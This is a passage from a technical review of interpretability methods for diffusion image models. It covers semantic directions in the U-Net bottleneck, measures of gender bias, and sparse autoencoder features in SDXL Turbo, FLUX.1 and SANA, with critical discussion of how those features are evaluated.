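For most edits in their paper, Kwon and colleagues use a small network that computes a separate shift for each image from its bottleneck activations, rather than a fixed direction. To test whether a fixed vector would work, they averaged the shifts over 20 images and got almost identical results for faces. This result is better evidence for a shared direction than the per-image edits are.

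### Finding a direction

Training uses CLIP to compare the edited and original images, and rewards the small network for changes that match the difference between two text descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face". A second loss term keeps the rest of the image close to the original. Training takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, and each attribute needs its own training.

Labelled examples offer a simpler way to find directions. Haas and colleagues generated faces and used a classifier to score them on 40 attributes. For each attribute, they subtracted the average bottleneck activations of the lowest-scoring faces from those of the highest-scoring ones. In their example, the smile direction converged after a few labelled images, while a direction computed the same way from the initial noise needed more than 200.

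Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the direction along which the activations of many generated images vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Haas and colleagues applied it separately at each denoising step and found components for pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length had little effect, and longer random directions degraded the picture. The components mostly change the whole face, so they don't include small movements such as closing the eyes.

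To find local changes, Haas and colleagues look for the small shift in a particular image's bottleneck that most changes the predicted noise. They use the Jacobian $J=\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial h_t$, in which each column gives the change in the predicted noise for a small change in one bottleneck number. The direction with the largest effect is the leading right singular vector of $J$, which is also the leading eigenvector of $J^\top J$.

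Take a bottleneck of two numbers and a prediction of two pixels, with

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the initial guess $(1,0)$ by $J^\top J$ gives $(5,4)$, and multiplying again gives $(41,40)$. With further multiplications, the vector, scaled to length one, approaches $(0.71,0.71)$. A unit step in this direction changes the prediction by 3, while a unit step along the other singular vector, $(0.71,-0.71)$, changes it by only 1. A mask that keeps only the first pixel reduces the Jacobian to its first row, $(2,1)$, and the direction that changes that pixel most is $(0.89,0.45)$. Haas and colleagues use such a mask to find edits for a chosen part of the face.

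This repeated multiplication is called power iteration. It is useful because the face model's real Jacobian has more than six billion entries, and automatic differentiation can multiply by $J^\top J$ without storing $J$. The method found directions that open the mouth, close the eyes and raise the eyebrows. Each came from a single image but had a similar effect on others. The method ranks directions by the size of the change they produce, so a person still has to look at the images to find out what each one does.

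Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, a different group from the one that scored attention heads, use the other half of the U-Net. They take the Jacobian $J_z=\partial h_t/\partial z_t$, which describes how the bottleneck responds to changes in the noisy image. They measure a small change $v$ to that image by how far it moves the bottleneck:

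$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2=v^\top J_z^\top J_z v.$$

This is a pullback metric, which measures distance in one space by the distance it produces in another. If $J_z$ were the small matrix above, the steps $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ would have pullback lengths of 3 and 1, although both have an ordinary length of 1. The leading singular vectors are again the directions to try, but the program adds them to the noisy image rather than to the bottleneck. To save computation, Park and colleagues sum each bottleneck channel over its grid positions, so their measure ignores where in the image a feature occurs.

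At the first denoising step, the leading directions of 100 images overlapped far more than random directions would. Averaging the matching directions gave edits that worked on many faces. Edits at this step changed coarse properties such as hair length, while edits halfway through denoising changed make-up and wrinkles. Later steps have many directions of similar strength, which makes it hard to match them between images.

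Park and colleagues also tried principal components in the bottleneck and report severe distortion or entanglement, whereas Haas and colleagues show clean edits. The results may differ because Park and colleagues summed each channel over its positions, while Haas and colleagues kept all 64 positions.

### Glasses that add years

A direction for glasses can also make a person look older. The difference between the averages for people with and without glasses includes everything that differs between those groups in the training pictures. Haas and colleagues try to remove an unwanted attribute by subtracting the part of the first direction $v_1$ that lies along the second, $v_2$:

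$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2.$$

They did this for five attributes, removing all the unwanted ones at once, and used CLIP to score the changes in repeated samples of 100 faces. The table compares the intended change with the largest unintended one.

| Direction | Intended change, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended change, after subtraction | Largest side effect, after subtraction |
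|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Three of the five original directions affected another attribute more than their own. Subtraction helped in every row, but the glasses direction still raised the hat score almost as much as the glasses score. Two vectors at right angles in the bottleneck may not change the picture independently, because later layers can mix them again. CLIP may also add to the apparent entanglement if it tends to associate glasses with age.

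Directions found without labels can also mix attributes. Park and colleagues' direction for long hair, for example, turned a man into a woman. They attribute this to the scarcity of men with long hair in the training data. If the model has learned to associate long hair with women, a better estimate of the direction won't separate them.

### What bypasses the bottleneck

The skip connections let information pass around the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two images at every step while keeping the initial noise and all later random noise fixed. This swapped the people's gender and other high-level properties but left the backgrounds in place. Thus, h-space strongly influences who is in the picture but does not fully determine the image.

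This fits Kwon and colleagues' report that their edits change the main object but seldom the overall style or surrounding objects. However, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that in a latent diffusion model, the h-space activations of different artists' pictures form separate clusters at several noise levels. The two results are compatible because the bottleneck can contain enough information to recognise an artist even if the model produces most of the brushwork through the skip connections.

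### From faces to prompts

Face datasets such as CelebA-HQ suit this method unusually well because the pictures are aligned. The mouth is always in about the same cells of the 8×8 grid, so a fixed shift in those cells affects the mouth of every face. In an ordinary photograph, a mouth may be anywhere or absent. Haas and colleagues found that the principal components and Jacobian directions of models trained on churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret than those for faces, and they also attribute the difference to alignment.

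Kwon and colleagues could still turn one kind of object into another with a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds. But a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations, so they had to collect similar images before they could learn a direction. The claim that one shift works on all images therefore holds here only if the images are similar.

Park and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion and found fewer meaningful directions, some of which caused abrupt changes. One direction zoomed out in several images, but each prompt had its own set of shared directions, derived only from that prompt's images. They had turned off guidance during the edits, so its usual exaggeration of the prompt cannot explain these problems.

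The word "bottleneck" also fits these models less well. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) reports that the layer has 1,280 channels, on an 8×8 grid in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a 32×32 grid in SDXL. In version 1.5 that makes 81,920 values, five times as many as in the latent the model denoises. In SDXL it makes 1.3 million, twenty times as many as in the latent of a 1,024×1,024-pixel image. The layer is smaller than the latent only in resolution, so its size alone does not force the network to discard detail and keep the meaning.

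### Directions from prompts

SCALEX takes its vectors directly from prompts. It runs the model on each prompt and flattens the bottleneck activations into one long vector. *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, explains that these vectors are noisy because they also depend on the denoising step and the random seed. The researchers therefore compare only vectors from the same seed and average the differences over several seeds. They also add LCM-LoRA, a small set of extra weights that lets Stable Diffusion predict the finished image from any noise level, and record only the first pass.

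To measure gender bias, Zeng and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate ten neutral prompts for each of ten professions, and then added a female and a male version of each prompt. Let $h_0$, $h_f$ and $h_m$ be the three vectors, and let $d$ be the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The bias score is

$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0).$$

If the neutral vector is 0.10 from the female vector and 0.06 from the male vector, the score is 0.04, which means "a pilot" is closer to "a male pilot". The researchers also generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them as men or women.

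| Profession | Female images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bias score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Female images, SDXL | Bias score, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.3% | −0.0003 | 60.0% | 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 41.7% | 0.0088 | 33.3% | 0.0172 |
| Chef | 11.7% | 0.0138 | 3.3% | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25.0% | 0.0145 | 10.0% | 0.0398 |
| Farmer | 23.3% | 0.0153 | 10.0% | 0.0472 |
| Doctor | 45.0% | 0.0170 | 23.3% | 0.0371 |
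| Police officer | 10.0% | 0.0295 | 6.7% | 0.0616 |
| Engineer | 1.7% | 0.0394 | 6.7% | 0.0428 |
| Construction worker | 1.7% | 0.0428 | 0.0% | 0.0736 |
| Pilot | 1.7% | 0.0470 | 0.0% | 0.0917 |

Across the ten professions, the correlation between the score and the share of women is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. The score separates the professions at the extremes well, but not those in the middle. Chefs and doctors have similar scores in version 1.5, yet women appear in 12% of the images of chefs and 45% of the images of doctors. Four of the hundred supposedly neutral prompts contain "his" or "her", as in "A lawyer reviewing documents at his desk", which affects the results for teachers, lawyers and scientists.

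Replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" or with pronouns gave similar results in both models. In SDXL, results correlated less well with those from the original wording for longer phrases such as "a doctor who is a woman" (0.66) and for titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." (0.50).

The method can also find associations that nobody named in advance. Zeng and colleagues clustered the vectors of 24,700 captions of food pictures. Most clusters contained a type of dish, such as soups or sandwiches, but one contained food on square plates and another contained food on rectangular plates.

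The correlations alone do not show that the bottleneck causes the bias, because the prompt influences both the activations and the picture. The preference for male pilots may already be present in the text encoder's vectors, and computing the same score from those vectors would show how much the U-Net adds. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives better causal evidence. They subtracted the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference during generation, which turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. The vectors also worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the extra weights, though again only a few pictures show this.

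### A convenient place to push

The edits show that changing h-space can change an image's semantic content. The exchange of activations between two faces is the best evidence for the stronger claim that this content is encoded in h-space. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) similarly combine the bottleneck features of two images to put the content of one into the other.

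Kwon and colleagues also trained edits at other layers of the face model. The layers just before and after the bottleneck produced the desired changes too, though they were harder to tune. Earlier layers had hardly any visible effect, and later ones produced severe artefacts. Park and colleagues got comparable edits by changing the noisy image itself. Since the same property can be altered at several points along the network, it is not localized at any one of them.

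The bottleneck's position in the network is enough to explain why editing there works so well. Each cell of the 8×8 grid corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square and can draw on a much larger area, so one vector can change a whole mouth at once. The upsampling half of the network then fits the change into the picture. Therefore, h-space is better understood as a convenient place to make edits than as the place where a U-Net represents meaning. To test the latter view, one could replace the bottleneck activations with their average over many images and leave the skip connections intact. If the prompt's objects and their properties still appeared in the image, the model would not need h-space to represent them.

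Diffusion transformers have no U-Net bottleneck, and Zeng and colleagues leave adapting SCALEX to them for future work. Semantic directions can still exist without a bottleneck, since Baek and colleagues found a direction in the keys of FLUX.1 that restores missing objects. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on h-space. They can train these on any layer to learn thousands of vectors at once.

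## Sparse autoencoder features and how they are tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of vectors from a layer's activations without labels, and gives a rule for when each vector is present. Researchers adopted the method from work on language models, where it was used because single neurons are hard to interpret.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

A neuron is one entry of a network's hidden activations, usually in an MLP layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, describes the problem of polysemanticity, in which one neuron activates in several unrelated contexts. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction across many neurons.

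Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent "cat" as $(0.87, 0.5)$, "wheel" as $(-0.87, 0.5)$ and "tower" as $(0, -1)$. The second neuron has the value 0.5 for both cats and wheels, so on its own it looks like a neuron for cats and wheels. The values of both neurons together distinguish all three properties. But equal amounts of all three add up to zero, so superposition works only if few of the properties occur at the same time.

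Larger networks can fit far more nearly orthogonal directions. Surkov and colleagues cite a bound by which a space of $d$ dimensions has at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ directions whose pairwise dot products don't exceed $\varepsilon$. For the 1,280 channels of an SDXL transformer block and $\varepsilon=0.3$, that is at least about 1.8 million directions, though there is no evidence that the model uses that many.

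### The autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover such directions from examples. It takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\bigr),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the ReLU removes any negative ones that remain. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one for each feature, weighted by these scores. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes

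$$L=\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert h-h'_{\text{aux}}\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains dead features to reconstruct $h$ on their own, as $h'_{\text{aux}}$. These features are never among the top $k$, so they would otherwise go untrained. In Surkov and colleagues' version, a feature counts as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million examples, and $\alpha$ is 1/32.

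Suppose an SAE has found the three vectors above and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with no offsets. An activation with two parts cat and one part wheel is $(0.87, 1.5)$, and its three scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE recovers the cat at 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the wheel, because the cat vector points partly away from the wheel vector and cancels its score. The squared error is 0.75, a quarter of the activation's squared length of 3. A trained encoder can do better, but the problem remains.

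An SAE feature has an encoder row that determines when it is active and a decoder column that an experimenter can add to the activations. A neuron also has both parts, but the architecture fixes the number of neurons. An h-space direction has only the vector to add, with no rule for when the property is present. Many h-space directions also cover the whole grid, so a smile direction changes fixed cells and depends on the faces being aligned. An SAE uses the same weights at every position, so one feature can mark a mouth anywhere in the picture.

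### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched them off one at a time for five prompts and picked the four that seemed to matter most. They then ran the model in one step on 1.5 million captions and recorded what each of the four blocks added to the residual stream. With 16×16 positions per image, this gave 384 million vectors for each block. They trained a separate SAE on each block's vectors. Each SAE had 5,120 features, four times the number of channels, and none of these features were dead after training.

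One test measured how similar the images that activate a feature are, by drawing ten images from the top 5% for each feature and averaging the CLIP similarity over all pairs. Random pairs of images score 0.57, and images from the same prompt score 0.89. Another test raised each feature to six times its natural activation and measured how much the pixel values changed, on a scale up to 765, inside and outside the area where the feature was active.

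| Block | Apparent role | Image similarity, SAE features | Image similarity, neurons | Pixel change inside | Pixel change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 | 101.4 | 78.7 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 | 63.6 | 23.3 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 | 68.6 | 21.9 |

(The caption in the paper has "inside" and "outside" the other way round, which contradicts its text.)

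SAE features are more specific than neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0. Features of down.2.1 change the whole picture, which is consistent with a role in composition. GPT-4o's captions for them include "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Features of up.0.1 act locally. When Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and kept only one feature active in up.0.1, the result usually looked like a texture. These pictures had a higher CLIP similarity to the word "texture" (0.20) than photographs of real textures did (0.18). The areas that activate up.0.1 features are also more uniform in colour than the areas that activate features in the other blocks.

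Several mid.0 features respond to a place within an object, such as the left part of an animal's face or the left border of the main object. SDXL Turbo gets no explicit information about position, yet simple classifiers could predict the row and column from the input of each of the four blocks with at least 95% accuracy. Changing mid.0 features has only subtle effects on the picture.

The SAEs were trained only on one-step runs, but they also worked on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on the original SDXL with 20 steps. In plots by Surkov and colleagues, the explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces) stays high throughout both runs. In SDXL with 25 steps, a tiger-texture feature could put tiger stripes on a pirate's face. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, and the SAEs probably transfer because distillation left most of the vectors unchanged,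 so these results are weak evidence about unrelated models.

### Moving features from one picture to another

To compare features with simpler tools, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The model runs both from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the bunny and the pig. The program then picks features that are more active inside the pig, adds them to the bunny's run, and for most kinds of edit subtracts features that are more active inside the bunny. A feature's rank is

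$$\gamma_\rho=\frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'}s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'}s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}},$$

where $s_\rho$ is its average activation inside the outline. If a feature supplies 3% of the total activation in the pig and 0.5% in the bunny, its rank value is 0.025.

Surkov and colleagues took 296 examples from an existing editing benchmark, keeping only those in which both images and both outlines were right. The examples fall into nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour and style. They used larger values of $k$ here than in the first experiments (160 instead of 10) and compared the features with two alternatives. One moves individual neurons (51,200 per block), and the other, activation steering, moves the block's entire update inside the outline.

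At the same LPIPS distance from the original image, SAE features reached a higher CLIP similarity to the new prompt than neurons or steering in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Steering did well for such a simple method, and moving more SAE features brings the result closer to steering's, apart from the reconstruction error. The SAE also makes it possible to move just part of the difference.

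The features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came mostly from up.0.1, and those for the other categories mostly from up.0.0, which fits the roles in the table. Few came from down.2.1, even though its features had strong effects when people tried them by hand. This is partly because the ranking measures how much a feature's activation differs between the two runs, and two runs with the same noise and nearly the same words probably have similar compositions. A count of selected features therefore can't show which block influences the image most.

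### The bottleneck, other layers and the first transformers

In the 2024 workshop paper *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues trained SAEs on h-space. They report that changing a single SAE unit at a single denoising step, a smaller intervention than most h-space edits, produced meaningful changes in the image.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) used SAEs to study what kind of information each layer contains. They passed labelled photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, averaged each layer's activations over all positions, and trained SAEs with 81,920 features and $k=32$. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they computed the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten photographs that activated it most. A lower standard deviation is supposed to mean a purer feature.

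| Layer | 37 pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First upsampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second upsampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third upsampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The bottleneck is best at separating broad kinds of object, and the second upsampling block is best at separating breeds. But the measure treats class numbers as quantities, so confusing class 3 with class 4 counts as a smaller error than confusing it with class 30. Ten pets drawn at random from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10. The best layer scores 8.59, which is not far below that, so few of these features can be specific to one breed.

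A separate classifier trained on the same activations gives firmer evidence. It identified the breed with 88.6% accuracy from the U-Net's second upsampling block and 70.0% from its bottleneck. Accuracy was also 88.6% from block 14, in the middle of a diffusion transformer. The bottleneck's SAE features grouped photographs by how the animal was placed in the frame, but those of block 14 did not. Kim and colleagues did not change any features during generation, so their results do not show whether the layers that best predict the breed also determine it.

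### FLUX.1 and its dead features

The massive channels of diffusion transformers make SAEs harder to train. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1-schnell, mostly after double-stream block 18. More than 99% of the features were dead, although the SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance. Most of the variance lies in a few dozen directions that line up with individual channels, so an SAE can lower its error by reconstructing only those directions. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component had the same variance brought the share of dead features below 30%.

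They also tried Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which finds the weights on its dictionary entries with a search procedure instead of a trained encoder. The dictionary consists of real activation vectors, and ITDA adds a vector whenever the current dictionary reconstructs it badly. This takes minutes, and ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the SAEs at similar dictionary sizes.

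A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then received the images that most strongly activated each feature, with the active areas marked in blue, and wrote a description of what they had in common. In a second call, it scored how well the description fitted a marked image, from 0 to 1. SAEs and ITDA scored about the same and mostly higher than MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. The scores appear only as a histogram. The test used images that activate the feature strongly, so a description can score well even if the feature also responds to many other things.

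Shabalin and colleagues could steer the image by adding a feature's vector in a chosen area, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" and did nothing for "A person". Steering at every step left visible artefacts, so they stopped after five of seven steps. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE at layer 18 of FLUX.1-schnell, and got good results by adding the vector after that layer and again after every later one. This intervention is much stronger than the feature's normal contribution.

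### Choosing a feature by what activates it

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, test directly whether a feature that responds to something can also produce it. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of SAE and the treatment of the input. Each has 18,432 features. The experiment works as follows:

1. For each feature, the program collects the 64 images that activate it most and cuts out the patch around the strongest position in each.
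2. SigLIP 2, a model that like CLIP compares images with text, turns the patches into vectors, and the program averages them.
3. The user describes the desired change, for example "red dress". The program finds the feature whose average is closest to this text, or to the difference between "red dress" and "dress".
4. It adds the feature's decoder vector inside the outline of the dress at every denoising step, with the prompt and the noise unchanged.

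Without subtracting "dress", the full description may retrieve a feature for dresses in general. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 cases, including turning a wooden chair into metal and opening an umbrella. They also tried the SANA-Sprint features on SANA, the multi-step model that SANA-Sprint is based on. The table gives the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the region and the description, in thousandths.

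| What changed | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Difference between the two prompts' activations | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| One feature, best SAE, with subtraction | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| One feature, mean of 15 SAEs, with subtraction | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| One feature, mean of 15 SAEs, without subtraction | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

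A single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from the full difference in activations. Computing the full difference requires generating the target image first. Colours and patterns were easier to change than shape or state. Outside the region, the best SANA-Sprint features changed the picture about as much (LPIPS of 0.166) as the full difference did (0.147), and much less than a new prompt did (0.393).

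These gains are probably too high. The program tried ten strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 similarity, so even a useless vector would often show a positive gain. SigLIP 2 also chose the features. Testing a random feature would show how much of the 30.6 comes from picking the best of ten strengths, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The difference between 21.8 and 30.6 is more informative, because both used the same selection and differed only in the choice of feature.

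### From "fires on cats" to "uses a cat feature"

It is tempting to look at a feature's top images, see cats in all of them, and conclude that the model has a cat feature and draws cats with it. That conclusion needs several premises, each of which could be false while the ones before it are true:

1. The feature is active on cats generally, and seldom on anything else.
2. Its vector reflects how the model represents cats, and is more than one of many ways to divide up the activations.
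3. Adding the vector makes a picture more like a cat, and adding other vectors of the same length does not.
4. Removing it from a picture of a cat takes away the cat and leaves the rest.
5. Later layers depend on it when the model draws a cat without anyone intervening.

The images that activate a feature most strongly don't show how often it misses the concept it seems to represent. For each down.2.1 feature, Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 captions most similar to the feature's description. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, against 6% for a random comparison, and it was active on more than a tenth of the picture in 40%. Some of the misses may be due to inaccurate descriptions. Two problems known from language models may also contribute. A large dictionary can split one concept into several narrower features, and a general feature can be inactive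 where a more specific one is active. For example, a "cat" feature may miss Siamese cats if "Siamese cat" has its own feature. Some features are still good detectors. Xu and colleagues found one in SANA-Sprint that ranked an image with nudity above one without in 98% of pairs, on 118 images they had not used to find it.

The results from Shabalin and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that SAE features reflect the model's own representation. SAEs and ITDA described FLUX.1 about equally well by their automated scores, but ITDA's entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features stood for objects such as hats and faces. The two methods therefore can't both have found the one correct list of the model's features. Xu and colleagues also cite work on language models in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features when only the random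 seed changed.

A low reconstruction error is not enough to show that an SAE's features describe the activations well. One SAE for Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance with 1.5% of its features in use. Xu and colleagues pool all channels when they compute the variance, so a channel with a constant large value adds to the total even though it never changes. With the channel sizes assumed earlier for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model's one massive channel would make up about 90% of the pooled variance, and an SAE can reproduce that channel with its offset alone.

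An SAE's reconstruction error can also matter. With $k=10$, the SAE for down.2.1 explained 73.7% of the variance and the one for mid.0 only 58.8%. Yet replacing the block's update with its reconstruction changed the image more for down.2.1 (an LPIPS distance of 0.26) than for mid.0 (0.16). Surkov and colleagues avoid this error in their edits by adding vectors to the original activations, but this also leaves in place any part of "cat" that the SAE failed to capture.

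One way to test a feature is to add it during image generation and check whether it has the expected effect. For down.2.1, the evidence that features pass this test is good. When Surkov and colleagues switched on single features with an empty prompt, the CLIP similarity between the resulting images and the feature's description was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that naturally activate the feature and 0.12 for random images. In other blocks, the images that most strongly activate a feature are a less reliable guide to what adding it will do. Of the nine most active up.0.0 features on one prompt, six had the expected effect, but a feature that responds to pavilions did not. The mid.0 features have easily recognizable top images but hardly any effect when added. The anime feature in FLUX.1 worked only when the image was already a cartoon.

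Xu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that they choose features by what activates them, while a feature's effect depends on what its decoder vector does to later layers. That vector is trained only to help reconstruct the activations. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark for language models, in which SAE steering did worse than prompting and other simple methods. The results for images on RIEBench are better, but they come from a comparison with neurons and activation steering, which a user who could change the prompt would need less.

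Xu and colleagues tried to suppress ten artistic styles, using one SAE feature for each. With the best SAE for SANA-Sprint, a classifier failed to recognize the suppressed style in 53.8% of images, and with the best for Nitro-1-PixArt, in 44.0%, while at least 90% of other styles and objects remained recognizable. When a different style's feature was used, these rates fell to 3.5% and 1.2%, no more than the classifier's error rate on unmodified images. But the intervention only acts where the feature exceeds a threshold, and another style's feature may rarely do so. The comparison therefore shows that the intervention leaves other styles alone, but not that the style would remain recognizable after an equally large change in a random direction.

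The intervention also reverses the feature's vector rather than just removing it, because it multiplies the activation by a negative number. Surkov and colleagues do the same to remove strings of lights and background figures from a party scene. They subtract six times the feature's contribution, which leaves minus five times that contribution. As with reversing an attention head's output, this does not show that the model needs the feature. In FLUX.1, negative steering removed only small details.

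None of these experiments tests whether the model depends on the feature in normal use. A direct test would subtract exactly the feature's natural contribution when the prompt asks for a cat, and compare the result with subtracting a random vector of the same length. If the cat still appeared, one would repeat the test with all the features that respond to cats, since the concept may be split among them, and then with the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Recording the features of later blocks at the same time would show whether any of them respond to the loss. This is feasible in SDXL Turbo with the existing dictionaries, because SAEs are available for four blocks and generating a picture takes only one step.

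## Sparse features across the denoising steps

A 50-step run of Stable Diffusion passes through the same layer 50 times, with different activations each time. Suppose an SAE feature is active on a cat at step 5, when the cat is hardly more than a blur in the estimate of the clean image, and again at step 45, when only fine detail is left to draw. Whether these activations count as one feature or two depends on how researchers train the SAE, which also affects what they can conclude about when layout, objects and style form during the run.

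Activations at nearby steps are similar. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded the update that the bottleneck's cross-attention layer adds in Stable Diffusion 1.5, at six steps spaced about ten apart. Copying each activation forward explained 57% of the variance at the next recorded step, and a linear prediction explained 67%. After the first 10 to 15 steps, the activations differed from step to step mainly in scale.

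### What counts as the same feature

The option that needs the least compute is to train a dictionary on one step and reuse it at all the others, as Surkov and colleagues did when they applied their one-step SDXL Turbo dictionaries to longer runs. Each feature is then one vector with one rule for when it is active. But the dictionary may lack features that appear only at other steps. Training on activations from all steps lets the dictionary learn those features, although the same rule still has to work on both noisy and nearly clean activations.

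Researchers can also train a separate SAE for each denoising step. Each SAE then fits its own step's activations well, but feature 1,722 at the first step may be unrelated to feature 1,722 at the last, so researchers have to match the features across steps afterwards.

A step-conditioned SAE uses one dictionary for all denoising steps and adjusts its input according to the step. Each feature keeps the same vector throughout, but the rule for when it is active changes from step to step.

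Finally, an SAE can learn from whole trajectories. Each input is one long vector that joins the activations at one image position from all the recorded steps. Each feature then has a different vector for each step but only one activation at each position for the entire run.

### Layout and style with separate dictionaries

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used recognition models to name and outline the objects. For example, they labeled a feature "church" if the intersection over union of its active area and a church's outline was above 0.5. They then averaged the Word2Vec vectors of each feature's labels (Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that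 occur in similar contexts).

With these labels, the program can predict the layout of an unfinished picture. It gives each image position a word vector based on its most active features, then marks the positions whose vectors are close to the one for "church". At the first step, outlines predicted from the bottleneck had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with those in the finished images, even though the estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognizable yet. This score is modest, since an outline around the whole image scored about 0.2 in the tests of DAAM, though on different pictures. The predictions were much better by the middle step and improved little after that.

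To find out when the layout can still change, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of the image. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be what the bottleneck block adds at position $(i,j)$, $C$ the set of features with the object's label, $f_c$ their decoder vectors, and $\lVert Z_{ij}\rVert$ the length of the SAE's activation vector there. The changed update is

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta\,\lVert Z_{ij}\rVert\sum_{c\in C}f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter,}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij}-\sum_{c\in C}f_c & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

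The paper describes the second line as setting the features to zero. Zeroing them would require subtracting each vector multiplied by its activation, but the printed formula subtracts the same amount even where a feature is inactive.

To change style, they added a single feature's vector at every position, scaled in a similar way. They tested ten objects in all four quarters, and three global features (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand) on 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels by any amount.

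| | Early (first 40% of the run) | Middle (next 40%) | Final (last 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter (chance is 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Strength $\beta$ for placement | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Successful style edits | 69% | 93% | 78% |
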